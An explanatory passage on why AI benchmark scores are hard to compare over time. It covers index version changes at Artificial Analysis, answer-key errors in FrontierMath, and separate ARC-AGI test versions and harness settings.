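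Opus 5.5 scored five points higher than Astra on the same version, but comparing its 58 with Astra's old 61 would make Astra look three points better. A chart that joined the versions would show the best score falling in September, when a stronger model arrived.

Astra's two scores aren't enough to convert other models' scores from the old version to the new one. Subtracting eight points turns 61 into 53, but so does multiplying by 0.87. A model with 30 points on the old version would get 22 by the first method and 26 by the second. Choosing between the two methods would require scores on both versions for several models of different strengths.

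A reader can compare a 2024 model with a late-2026 one only if Artificial Analysis has scored both on the same version of its index. A trend that crosses versions isn't reliable without a conversion. The index still serves its main purpose, helping people choose between currently available models, because they need only the latest table for that.

### When the answer key is wrong

Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Results from before such repairs can remain useful, but their percentages can be misleading.

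The errors matter most for models in the middle of the range. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems that counted on the old set, or 38%. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and correct answers to them counted as wrong, the model would have solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. This is an extreme case, because some errors may not have affected the marking, but it shows how much a score could change when the model has not.

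In that case, the highest possible score on the old set would also have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. Models could have kept improving while their scores stalled, and people might have blamed the models for a limit caused by the answer key.

The correction hardly affects a comparison between a 2024 model, which would presumably have scored close to zero on Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of it. The shape of the rise between them is less certain, and readers would need corrected scores for the intermediate models to trust it.

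### ARC Prize starts again

ARC Prize scores each version of its test separately rather than trying to maintain one continuous series of scores. ARC-AGI-1, the first version, asks the test-taker to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to another. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments that the test-taker must explore to find out what to do. In July 2026 ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 97.5% on the first test and 30.16% on the third. These are scores for the same model on different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in ability.

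Since the two tests require different things, a new number is the honest choice. It also gives a nearly saturated series room to measure new models, but it makes progress seem to start from zero each time.

Even a new test can need revising. The March 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper gave the best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April version gave 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, so the leader changed within weeks. Both scores were so close to zero that the models' order was very weak evidence of their relative ability. The revision would have mattered much more if the two models had scored 50% and 60%.

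Test conditions have mattered far more since then. In September, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with its own standard software, and 99.9% on the same day with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. A chart that compared Opus 5's score on the standard software with Astra's higher score would show a rise of 70 points since July, but more than half of that rise would come from the change in software.

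Neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-3 is much help in measuring how far a model from 2024 trails those of late 2026. The best models now score so close to 100% on ARC-AGI-1 that it shows which model is better but not by how much. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%, so a 2024 model would almost certainly score about zero.
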